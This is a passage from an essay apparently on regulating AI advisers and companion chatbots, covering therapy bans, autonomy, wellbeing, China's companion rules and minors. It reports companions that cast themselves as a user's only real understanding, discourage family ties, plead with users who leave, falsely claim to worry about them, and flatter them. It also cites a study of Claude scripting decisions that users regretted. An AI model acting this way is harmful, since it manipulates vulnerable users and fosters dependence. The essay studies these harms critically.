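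The case for Illinois's ban on AI therapy is stronger than it appears from these numbers. A physician can check an acne prescription against a photograph and a list of allergies in a minute, but no one can tell from a single session whether therapy is working. Until the legislature has a way to measure harm, a ban is safer for people who would otherwise see a therapist. The problem is that the ban most clearly covers companies that openly offer AI therapy, which are also the most likely to test their products and hire clinicians. A lonely man who tells a general-purpose chatbot about his depression may get much the same conversation from a company that never calls it therapy. Whether talk therapy is protected speech is a further question for the courts.

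A staged permit for therapy chatbots could borrow from both states. Clinicians would read every conversation with the first few hundred users, measure their symptoms over several months and compare the results with those of people on a waiting list. The regulator would widen access only if users did better, and would require new tests after a major update. General-purpose chatbots could follow a narrower rule like California's Assembly Bill 489, which, as Chen and colleagues explain, forbids AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is providing the care. That rule prevents deception while still letting people who understand that they are talking to an AI have these conversations.

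### Compared with no adviser at all

Critics of restriction reply that many people have no doctor or therapist for AI to replace. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, and some of them would otherwise ask nobody. For those people, an AI adviser is worth having if it is better than guessing, even if it is worse than a professional.

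Often the realistic alternative to AI advice is the internet. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, to compare replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, without knowing who had written each reply. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above even the most popular human ones, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. However, they were predicting what would help strangers, and the study did not test the advice by having anyone follow it. The researchers also excluded crises and other distressing posts, so the comparison covers the questions least likely to require a licence.

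The argument that AI advice helps people who would otherwise get none fails if a cheap AI adviser draws too many people away from a better one. Suppose that, of 100 people with depression, 40 would see a therapist and 60 would see nobody. Half of those who see a therapist recover, compared with 30% of those who use a chatbot and 20% of those who get no help. If all 60 use the chatbot, six more of them recover on average. Each person who switches from a therapist to the chatbot becomes 20 percentage points less likely to recover, so the chatbot reduces total recoveries only if more than 30 of the 40 switch. If only 22% of chatbot users recovered, five people switching would be enough to reduce the total.

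These figures are invented, but a regulator could measure the real ones by asking users what care they had before and what they gave up. The answer will vary with the place, the problem and who uses the chatbot, and the users may not be the people who most need it. In the Sichuan hospital, the patients who took up the offer tended to be younger and employed, although it was free.

The access argument is therefore a good reason to reject bans and expensive licences for low-risk advice, and any rule that assumes everyone can see a professional. It is a poor reason to allow faults that a provider could fix cheaply. A woman with no therapist may be better off with a chatbot that always agrees with her than with nothing, but she would be better off still with one that told her when she was wrong, and a rule requiring this would not stop her from getting advice.

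## Does respect for autonomy support restriction or count against it?

A man who asks a chatbot how to answer every message from his girlfriend may send better messages than he would have written himself, but he may also lose the habit of deciding what he wants to say. A legislator could limit such systems to protect his autonomy, but the man could also appeal to autonomy in replying that how he writes to his girlfriend is his own business.

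### A capacity and a right

*Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003, revised 2025) lists four meanings of "autonomy" that Joel Feinberg identified: the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually governing oneself, a personal ideal, and a set of rights over one's own life. Disputes about restriction mostly concern the capacity and the rights. The capacity can weaken, so if a system's design leaves someone unable to get through an evening without asking it what to do next, a legislator who values autonomy has a reason to change the design. But other people must respect a person's right to decide even when that person decides badly.

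Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, gives the example of a middle-aged woman visiting her parents. When she was small, they could make her eat her broccoli with only her welfare in mind. If they press it on her now, over her protests, they disrespect her, even if they are right that she would be better off eating it. Darwall concludes that paternalism is objectionable mainly because it ignores people's authority over their own choices, whether or not it misjudges what is good for them.

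Protecting people's capacity to run their own lives can therefore conflict with respecting their right to do so. A limit on session length might improve that capacity on average, but it would also override the choice of every user who had decided to continue. Someone who treats autonomy as a good to promote could accept that tradeoff, while someone who treats it as a right that each person holds against everyone else would need a further reason to accept it.

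According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative dimensions of autonomy* (1998), much contemporary ethical theory derives the right to act on one's own judgement from the capacity for autonomy. The usual view is that everyone above a threshold of capacity has this right equally, and that most adults are above it. People vary greatly in how well they govern themselves, so if the right varied with capacity, a careful planner would have more of it than her impulsive brother. On the threshold view, a legislator could not infer that users who have lost some of the capacity have lost some of the right, and a habit that takes up someone's evenings will rarely bring her below the threshold.

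The right to decide also protects users from providers. A company that hides the cancel button, or has a companion AI plead with a user who is leaving, obstructs a decision the user has already made. A rule against these practices restricts the company without limiting the user's authority to decide, so here too the right supports restriction.

### What makes a desire one's own

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people, unlike other animals, have wishes about their own desires. Pomona College's course notes on his paper explain the idea with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and wants not to act on that desire, but he does. The "wanton" addict has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he would have wanted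 it however he felt about being addicted.

Gerald Dworkin objected that Frankfurt looked at particular desires over short periods. Dworkin asks whether a person can reflect on her desires over time and accept or change them (Lee 2023, *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*). She must do this without undue influence, such as misinformation, threats or brainwashing. Dworkin added this condition because someone else may have planted both her desires and her wishes about them.

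If a desire is hers because she endorses it, something must also make the endorsement hers, and critics see no natural point at which this demand for a further basis would end. The philosopher John Christman instead asks whether she would have resisted the process that produced the desire, given the chance.

Relational accounts give other people a larger role in autonomy. Feminist philosophers developed them in response to the ideal of a self-made man who needs nobody. Lee discusses the painter Paul Gauguin, who was admired for leaving his family to pursue his art, although his career had depended on their support. On these accounts, people learn to judge for themselves through their relationships with others, and they keep the ability partly because friends and family listen to them and argue back. Relationships can also damage it, as when one partner dominates the other. Relying on someone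 is not in itself a loss of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* notes that "relational" may simply mean that autonomy does not require self-sufficiency.

### Four hours a day

Helen, a hypothetical payroll clerk, talks to a companion system from eight until midnight every evening, which is about a quarter of her waking hours.

Suppose a woman who spends four hours an evening with an AI companion is content. She knows what the companion is, has thought about how she spends her time and wants to continue. She also sees her sister on Sundays and argues with colleagues at lunch. On Frankfurt's account, she spends her evenings autonomously, even if she would find it very hard to stop. A relational philosopher would add that her sister and colleagues keep her exercising her judgement. Nobody would question her autonomy if she spent the same four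 hours reading novels, so the hours alone are not evidence that she has lost any.

Now suppose Helen wants to stop. At work she decides to go to bed at ten, but at ten she keeps typing. Here dependence is a loss of self-government in a plain sense, because she has made a decision and cannot carry it out. The loss is limited to one activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about addicted smokers, who govern most of their lives well. Such a limited loss gives nobody a reason to take over Helen's other decisions. Someone who wants a companion more while liking it less is in a different state. She may never have asked herself whether she wants to continue, which makes her closer to Frankfurt's wanton.

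Helen may instead be unaware of how the provider designed her companion. Some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees had companions that presented themselves as the only ones who could understand their users. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not see how much such fulfilment meant to her. Suppose Helen's companion makes similar remarks because the provider trained it to say whatever kept people talking. Christman's test depends on how she would react to learning this. The desire would still seem to be hers if she didn't mind and carried on, but not if she felt tricked. A law requiring providers to disclose what they train for would let her find out.

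But she would be judging with a mind the companion had helped to shape. The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger's *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* starts from the fact that other people's reactions form much of our self-image, so that someone whose jokes get laughs comes to think she is funny. If a companion has told Helen for a year that she is too sensitive for ordinary company, she may endorse spending her evenings with it because she believes what it told her. Parents and husbands shape people's views of themselves too, so influence alone cannot disqualify her judgement. The influence counts against the provider if the remark is false and the provider profits from her believing it.

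Finally, suppose Helen has no other company. This doesn't change Frankfurt's question, but on a relational account it matters how she came to be alone. If the companion discouraged her from seeing friends, it deprived her of the people who would have told her when she was wrong. If her friends had already died or moved away, the companion displaced nobody and may help her think, although a companion that always agrees will listen to her without challenging her. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes people using chatbots to explore moral and spiritual questions, and concludes that the systems give them a sense of directing themselves while constraining the conditions in which they do it.

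Some relational philosophers hold that people in sufficiently bad social conditions lack autonomy, whatever they think of their lives. If isolation counted as such a condition, the state could overrule Helen more freely than a user with a busy social life, although she has fewer alternatives and closing the app at nine would not give her company. That seems a good reason not to base a law on this version of the theory.

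### What is known about lost judgement

Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter of the *International AI Safety Report* to autonomy, which they describe as having values of one's own and being able to act on them. Both depend on skills such as understanding and planning, and much of the chapter's evidence concerns those skills. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another experiment, writing with a chatbot's help moved writers' opinions towards those it suggested.

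Losing a skill does not always reduce a person's control over her life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. The clinicians' loss of skill is more worrying, because somebody still has to notice when the AI misses a tumour.

There is less evidence on emotional dependence. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened attachment to it, but someone can be attached to a chatbot and still be able to stop using it. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers have few long-term studies, little access to real conversations and no agreed definition of autonomy for measuring it.

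Sharma and colleagues had such access, because two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, using software to read them to protect privacy. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the AI, or hand over actions and decisions that depended on the user's own values.

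A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. A severe risk of handing over actions appeared in about one in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The analysis software also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270. The true numbers are probably higher, since people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

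These rates are approximate. The larger model's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so "moderate" and "severe" counted as agreement. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow anyone over months. They did not compare users with people who took the same problem to a friend, who might also have told them to leave a boyfriend.

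The summaries of what users did are more informative. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word over 50 or more exchanges and gave advice such as waiting three to four hours before replying, and the users kept coming back to ask what to send next. Some who sent such messages regretted it at once and felt the words weren't theirs. These people had asked for verdicts and scripts, accepted them and seldom objected, so Claude had rarely imposed itself on them.

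In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment also received more approval than average. Approval was below average where users had acted against their values, and often said they regretted it, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. A satisfied user may therefore not have noticed the harm. Ordinary training doesn't reliably reduce disempowering replies either. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies with a model that Anthropic uses to stand in for human preferences, the share of disempowering replies barely changed.

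Conversations in which users showed strong attachment or treated Claude as an authority were more likely to contain signs of actual harm. About a quarter of users who relied heavily on Claude appeared to have no working support from other people, though most had some. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern, but from only 12 transcripts with signs of harm from companion systems. Users in these transcripts saw the chatbot as a genuine companion, confided in it and came to depend on it, but 12 cases are too few to show which of these came first.

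This evidence supports rules about how a system responds when people hand over their judgement more than it supports limits on hours of use. Before drafting the next message, a chatbot could ask the man what he wants his girlfriend to know, though asking every time would treat him as a pupil. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone else isn't a problem in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. A regulator could require providers to measure long runs of delegated personal decisions and publish the results, and let users turn off the chatbot's questions.

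### The case for adult choice

The complaint that paternalism insults people applies even when paternalism works. Darwall cites the philosopher Seanna Shiffrin, who thinks the wrong lies in substituting one's own judgement for another person's on a matter that is theirs to decide. If a legislator ends Helen's conversation at nine, Helen can object on this ground even if she sleeps better. How serious the complaint is depends on the measure. A clock on the screen hardly insults anyone, and most drivers put up with seat-belt laws.

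Choosing whom to confide in and how to spend an evening is part of how people make their lives their own, more so than choosing whether to wear a seat belt. Darwall distinguishes what benefits a person from what matters to her, and points out that an environmentalist may work for results that will come only after her death. Helen may likewise have reasons to keep her companion that no measure of mood would detect, so a trial showing no benefit would not settle whether she should stop. The comparison with marriage is weaker because the law arguably protects intimacy for the sake of two people, and the companion may have no interests at stake. But people also have a strong claim to be left alone with a diary, which has no interests either.

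A general limit would also burden some people more than others. A one-hour cap would matter little to someone who sees friends regularly and a great deal to a man who cannot leave his flat. A man whose speech is hard to follow may value talking to a system that never hurries him. A legislator might exempt such users, or might restrict them more because they seem vulnerable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people treat autonomy as an ideal with criteria to meet, they have judged some people with cognitive disabilities, and members of oppressed groups, to fall short. Restricting adults by category would repeat that judgement in law, and someone would have to decide who belonged in the category.

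Isolated and disabled users can be both the easiest to exploit and the ones with the most to lose. Regulators can respect these users' choices and still protect them from a provider's sales tactics, but that respect favours rules that change the companion's behaviour over rules that remove it.

### Limits that users set for themselves

A soft paternalist, who would interfere only with choices that are uninformed or not fully voluntary, can accept most of this and still help the Helen who wishes to stop. The law could require every companion system to let users set their own time limits. If Helen set a limit of ten o'clock at lunch but could cancel it at 9:59 that night, it would be useless, so a stricter limit should take effect immediately and a looser one only the next day. The provider would then be enforcing her own decision against a craving she doesn't want to act on, and a user who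 is content with her use need not set a limit.

Cooling-off periods suit decisions made during an emotional conversation. A user who buys a year's subscription while quarrelling with her companion chatbot could have two weeks to cancel. The timing of consent also matters because, as *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues, some vulnerabilities emerge only through continued interaction. Someone who agreed on the first day could not have known how attached she would be three months later, which is a reason to show her at that point how she has used the system and ask for her consent again.

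Users should also be able to leave a companion easily. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who over-relied on companion chatbots, recommends that a companion express no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user disengages. For adults, a rule against pleading with users who say goodbye would achieve much of the same effect. A provider should also let users cancel and delete an account as quickly as they opened it. This would cost providers little, so it is reasonable to require it before anyone has tested Knox and colleagues' suspicion that companions without a natural endpoint reduce autonomy.

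A legislator might go further and turn on a one-hour limit for everyone, with a button to turn it off. Defaults like this are nudges, which steer people without removing an option. The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, warns that nudging on the scale AI makes possible could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". One fixed default, set openly by law, is far from that. A companion that learned when each user was most tired and suggested logging off then would be much closer, even if the user went to bed as a result. Asking users to choose a limit, with "none" among the options, avoids steering them but takes up their attention. Koralus notes the same drawback when an employer makes staff decide about a pension before they can continue.

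All these measures rely at some point on the user's judgement, and they fail when the companion has already shaped it. A day's delay can give a craving time to pass, but it will not undo a belief that Helen has formed over a year. Someone who lets a chatbot make her decisions may ask it whether to set a limit. The people who depend most on a companion may be the least likely to restrict it, and those who do restrict it can switch to a rival app. A limit that applied across providers would prevent this, but someone would have to keep a record of who talks to companions and for how long.

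Soft paternalism also does little to help someone who chooses soundly from poor options. If Helen talks to an AI companion because nobody visits her, neither better information nor a pause will change her decision, but a bus route or a visiting scheme might.

The reply fails completely in the case where Helen is content. She has read how the provider trains her companion, knows that she could leave and has chosen not to set a limit. Reminding her of the time again would only be nagging. Anyone who still wants to shorten her evenings with the companion has to argue that they are worth less than she believes, and that argument can't be based on respect for her autonomy.

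## May a law rest on a view of what makes a life go well?

Arthur, a hypothetical 74-year-old retired bus driver, lost his wife three years ago. For two years he met former colleagues for lunch every Thursday, mostly out of duty, and came home feeling worse. Then he began talking to a companion system. He now sleeps well, laughs most evenings and says he is happier than at any time since the funeral. He has given up the lunches and sees nobody. He knows the companion is a program, and he wants no help.

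Arthur has made an informed choice, so anyone who thinks his life has got worse needs a theory of wellbeing, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort these theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*).

### Pleasure, desire and a list of goods

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham valued a pleasure by how long it lasts and how intense it is. By that measure Arthur is better off than he was, and it makes no difference that a program produces the pleasure. A hedonist could still worry about his future, since the conversations may grow stale or the provider may close, leaving him with nobody to ring. Mill added that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, and that people who have experienced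 both kinds should judge between them. Arthur has known both marriage and a companion system, so he can compare them better than most people who would pity him. But he can't have his wife back, so his choice is between the companion and the lunches.

The best-known objection to hedonism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine could give you whatever experiences you most valued for the rest of your life, such as the experience of writing a great novel, and you would not know you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and be a certain way, as well as have the experience of it. If he was right, one life can go better than another even if both feel the same from the inside.

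Hedonists can explain why most people are averse to the experience machine. People enjoy reading or playing games more when they are absorbed in them than when they are trying to maximise their own pleasure. Believing that such activities matter for their own sake may therefore increase pleasure even if the belief is false. The encyclopedia entry treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone.

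Arthur's situation also differs from the machine because he knows what he is talking to and can stop, and if the companion helps him mend his boiler, the boiler really works. Nozick's objection applies to him only where his happiness depends on something untrue, such as the belief that the companion missed him overnight.

On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and believing she has it is not enough. Arthur has what he wants if that is some conversation in the evenings, but if he wants someone to care whether he wakes up tomorrow, he probably doesn't have that, even if he feels well cared for.

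Simply adding up satisfied desires gives odd results. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. On this count, each dose improves the addict's life. A companion system that its user wanted more and enjoyed less would also score well. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and others ask what a person would want if fully informed. The second approach addresses cases like that of a young man who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no idea what life outside is like. A 25-year-old who has only ever had AI girlfriends resembles him, but Arthur does not. If Arthur knew everything relevant and still preferred the companion, an informed-desire theorist would have to accept that it was best for him.

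Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, Arthur has lost something even though he doesn't miss it. If pleasure is on the list, he has also gained something. The list alone doesn't determine how much friendship a cheerful evening is worth. Critics find it elitist to tell people that things they neither want nor enjoy are good for them. A hybrid theory avoids this objection by counting friendship as a benefit only to someone who enjoys or wants it. Arthur would then have lost little by giving up lunches he dreaded, but a great deal by drifting away from a friend he loved.

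### What a loneliness score leaves out

Arthur's score on a loneliness scale would improve, because the scale measures how he feels and he feels less left out than he did. According to the encyclopedia entry, many people involved in research on happiness seem to assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it is contented with it, which is roughly hedonism. Other psychologists measure more than contentment. Martin Seligman's list includes relationships, meaning and accomplishment as well as positive emotion and engagement. A researcher who counted the people Arthur had met in the past month would find far fewer than before.

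Both measurements would be accurate, and a larger sample would not show which matters more. A legislator who reads only that companion systems reduce loneliness has accepted a view of wellbeing without noticing. Some of the studies of these systems measured time with other people or support from friends as well as loneliness, so readers with different theories of wellbeing can find the result they care about.

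Legislators can agree that isolation is risky without agreeing about what makes a life good, because some of its dangers matter on every theory. If Arthur falls in his kitchen on a Monday, colleagues who expect him at lunch will wonder where he is by Thursday. An AI companion might call for help if he can reach it, but it can't drive him home from hospital or bring him soup. A hedonist has as much reason as anyone to worry about a man with nobody to do these things.

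### Selling a cure

Providers have an interest in describing companions as an answer to loneliness. Joi, which offers AI partners, claims that up to 75% of Generation Z believe such partners could fully replace human relationships. *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy*, on the Blog of the APA, repeats this figure without giving evidence for it. Even a sound survey with that result would only show what young people believe. The article also cites survey data in which 43% of companion users found AI companions better listeners, and 31% felt that AI understood them better than people did. Those answers are some evidence that companions comfort their users, but not that the comfort lasts.

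A provider that claims its companion system cures loneliness needs evidence of lasting relief, but the trials of ordinary companion systems found only brief relief. The provider could still honestly advertise that a conversation may make someone feel less alone that evening. Loneliness scores could not support advertising the system as "a friend who truly cares", because that is a claim about the system itself.

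A regulator can act against unsupported claims without a theory of the good life. The states suing OpenAI already accuse it of making unfounded claims about safety, and a claim to relieve loneliness can mislead buyers in the same way. A legislature could require any provider that advertises relief from loneliness to run a trial covering the kind of user and the length of time its advert implies. Arthur could still subscribe, and he would know what he was buying.

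### Is an AI friend a friend?

Arguments that AI friendship lacks something important usually start with mutual care. Aristotle called a friend "another self", whose good fortune benefits me too. Arthur could drive a sick colleague to the doctor, but he can't make his AI companion's life go better unless it has a life that can go well or badly. Some philosophers think AI systems might have such a life. If his companion does, it could benefit from Arthur's care, but he would also have a friend that a company could delete, and he might have duties towards that friend.

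A friend can also refuse. The Blog of the APA's article describes companions that always agree and never ask much in return. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the Chinese researcher Xin Yanyan argues that artificial intimacy lacks the conflict and friction of real social life, and that users who spend a long time in it may gradually reflect less on themselves. Providers could easily build companions that argue, and some companions already do. A refusal with something at stake is harder to build. A colleague who tells Arthur that he drinks too much risks an awkward lunch or the end of a friendship, and takes that risk because he cares what happens to Arthur. A companion's warning might be just as true and useful, but it would not be evidence that anyone cared about him.

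Finally, a person should know what the companion is. If Arthur takes comfort in thinking that it worries about him while the app is closed, he is probably mistaken. This defect is the easiest to repair, since a provider can stop its system from saying that it worries.

Defenders of AI companions reply that people have always taken comfort from things that are not friends. Readers grieve for fictional characters. Dogs are devoted to their owners but can't tell them when they have misjudged someone. People who pray alone may find consolation, even if atheists think nobody is listening. Hardly anyone concludes that novels, dogs and prayer make lives worse.

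Each comparison is imperfect. A novel ends, and it doesn't tell the reader that it loves him. A dog has needs of its own and gets its owner out to the park, where he meets other owners. The believer thinks somebody is listening, and often belongs to a congregation. Still, the comparisons show that comfort without friendship can be worth having, though not that it can replace friendship. A man who read novels all day and saw nobody would have lost the same thing as Arthur.

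The objection is therefore mainly that the companion replaces human company. The companion gives Arthur something good, and his loss, if he has one, is the missing company. A commenter on the blog's article argued that the need for AI companions is a symptom of social isolation. If that is right, a law that took away Arthur's companion would treat only the symptom and leave him with neither the companion nor human company.

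### Neutrality and perfectionism

Someone could be sure that Arthur's life has got worse and still think the state should leave him alone. As the encyclopedia's entry on wellbeing points out, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, and on some readings Mill combined a demanding view of the good life with a near-total ban on paternalism.

Liberals who believe in state neutrality go further and hold that governments should not take sides between rival views of the good life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) sets out several versions of this position. One allows the state to promote a good only with the consent of the people subject to it, and another only if society broadly agrees that it is good. A third, close to the views of the American philosopher John Rawls, bars the state from justifying its actions by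 appealing to a view of the good that reasonable people dispute. Rawls thought that careful and honest people would keep disagreeing about such views. The third version would rule out a law that restricted Arthur's companion on the grounds that friendship with a machine is inferior, since Arthur is reasonable and disagrees.

The same restriction might pass if legislators defended it as a way to prevent deception. This makes the third version easy to evade, because a legislator who finds AI romance distasteful can cite public health instead. To prevent this, some philosophers add that the state must not pursue even neutral aims by favouring one acceptable way of life over another. But this rule could also forbid policies that few people would feel wronged by, such as a health campaign that encouraged pensioners to make human friends.

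Perfectionists think the state may promote what is objectively good even when people disagree about it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, their leading recent defender, argued that strict neutrality "would undermine the chances of survival of many cherished aspects of our culture". Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, credits him with a way of combining perfectionism with liberalism. Raz held that many incompatible ways of life are good, so a state guided by his view would have no single ideal way of life to impose. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, adds that the effect on liberty depends on which goods a perfectionist recognises, and that including self-direction favours liberty. Raz valued autonomy, and he accepted a version of the harm principle for coercion while allowing the state to encourage good ways of life by other means.

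Neutralists object that a government that favours one way of life insults people who live differently. Perfectionists answer that a government which gives its reasons treats citizens as able to change their minds. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that some convictions are so central to people's search for meaning that a government which denigrates them puts those people at a disadvantage. How far her point applies to companion systems depends on the user. A woman who regards her companion as her husband has more reason to resent a leaflet calling such relationships worthless than Arthur, who might not mind. The leaflet could avoid the insult by saying instead that a human friend can visit you in hospital.

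Coercion also tends to fail by the perfectionist's own standards, because nobody can compel another person to take part in a valuable relationship. A council could do more for Arthur by paying for a lunch club and a minibus, and asking him what sort of company he likes. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* defends moderate perfectionism on the ground that the coercion it relies on is indirect and justifiable. The lunch club would involve indirect coercion of this kind, since Arthur's neighbours would have to pay tax to fund it but nobody would have to attend.

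A view of the good life can therefore support spending and encouragement, which Arthur is free to ignore. It is a poor basis for taking the companion away from him, because the legislator would have to be right both about a question that the main theories of wellbeing disagree on and about Arthur in particular.

### China's rules on emotional companionship

China has gone further than most countries in making providers responsible for users' emotional lives. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to the full translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Customer service and work assistants are exempt unless they involve such interaction. The measures' stated aims are the healthy development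 of these services, national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. On the day they took effect, Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described their purpose more plainly as curbing emotional dependency on companion bots.

The detailed provisions reflect a view of how people should live. Providers may not pander to users so heavily that they induce dependence and damage users' real relationships, and they may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Xin Yanyan's *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares a draft of the rules with laws in New York and California. On this reading, the American laws let individuals shape the relationship and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats the user as a member of a family and society.

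An adult like Arthur could still keep his companion. Its provider would have to remind him of the time after every two hours of continuous use, display a notice that he was talking to AI if he seemed excessively dependent, and stop at once when he asked to leave. The first two requirements may irritate him, but the third only carries out his own decision. The Measures even encourage providers to develop companionship for elderly people.

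The draft contained a more intrusive rule, which would have forbidden systems to imitate an elderly user's relatives, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). Under that rule, Arthur could not have had a companion that spoke like his wife. The ban might have prevented fraud, for instance by a system posing as a grandson who needs money, and a neutralist could accept that reason. But it would also have applied to a widower who knew what he was hearing and found it consoling. The final text drops the ban, as 辛 notes, and instead requires prominent risk warnings and guidance for older users.

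Some provisions of the Measures depend on the relationships they are meant to protect. If a user is clearly in mortal danger or suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Arthur sees nobody, so he may have no one to name. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose that regulators also consider users' mental condition. This would cover a depressed man of 40, whom the special rules for minors and the elderly do not cover. Providers would also have to examine users' private conversations more closely, and the Measures already expect them to detect dependence and extreme distress.

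The content rules give liberals a stronger reason to worry. The Measures forbid content that goes against core socialist values or harms the nation's honour, and they require training data to conform to those values. The government that protects Arthur's friendships also decides which political opinions his companion may express, which Raz's pluralism would not support. This combination illustrates why neutralists distrust even well-meant perfectionism, since whoever governs next inherits the power to promote good lives. A liberal state could still copy the rule on leaving a conversation, because that rule doesn't depend on any view of the good life.

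Fines are small, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, for violations that harm life or health. Regulators can also order a service to close, which would worry a large provider much more. Xinhua reported that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had recently suspended their AI agent features, but did not say whether the rules were the reason. If they were, some users lost features that the Measures allow.

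Nobody has yet shown that the rules improve anyone's life, and the official assessments may not show whether they do. Providers with at least a million registered users must report on matters such as how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages. The listed topics do not include whether users still see other people, although the Measures are meant to protect that contact.

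## What changes when the user is a child?

A nine-year-old who talks to a companion system every night has a much weaker claim to be left alone by legislators than Arthur, the widower who uses one. Even Mill, who opposed almost all paternalism towards adults, excluded children from his harm principle.

Children are still learning to judge people and promises. A nine-year-old may believe a chatbot that says it cries when she logs off, and she can't foresee how attached to it she will be in six months. Many of her choices are uninformed or not competent, so a soft paternalist can defend restrictions without showing what was wrong with any particular choice. Her consent to a provider's terms also carries little weight, because she doesn't understand how a record of her secrets could harm her at thirty.

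A child's parents also owe her care and need some authority to provide it, and the state supports them and steps in when they fail. The parents in Darwall's example did no wrong by insisting that their daughter eat her broccoli when she was small. A time limit would have overridden Helen's right to run her own life. A young child has little of that right yet, so a legislator can focus on the capacity for judgement she will need later.

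Parents and the state may disagree, however. A rule that parents can relax leaves the decision with them, while a fixed rule overrides a father who wants his shy son to practise conversation with a chatbot that has a personality. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, defended state action by saying that "parents can't compete" with technology companies' engineering and algorithms. That is a good reason for the state to regulate how a system behaves, which parents cannot change, but a weaker reason for it to decide how long their children use it.

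### How far does this reach at sixteen?

Nadia, a hypothetical sixteen-year-old, asks a chatbot about chemistry and sometimes about a break-up. She knows it is a program and may judge its advice better than many adults. In two years she will have the same choices as an adult, and she needs practice before then. Newsom made this point in 2025 when he vetoed an earlier bill that he feared could become a total ban for minors. "It is imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems," he wrote in his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

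CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, asked New York to protect only children under 13, the age used in federal privacy law. It argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing games. That is true, but 13 is too low a cutoff, because it would have excluded Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he died, and Adam Raine, who was 16.

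It would make sense to loosen the rules that depend on a child's immaturity as the child grows up. The case for limiting a child's hours of use, for example, weakens each year. A ban on deceiving the child doesn't depend on immaturity, since it would also be justified for an adult.

### What is known about teenagers?

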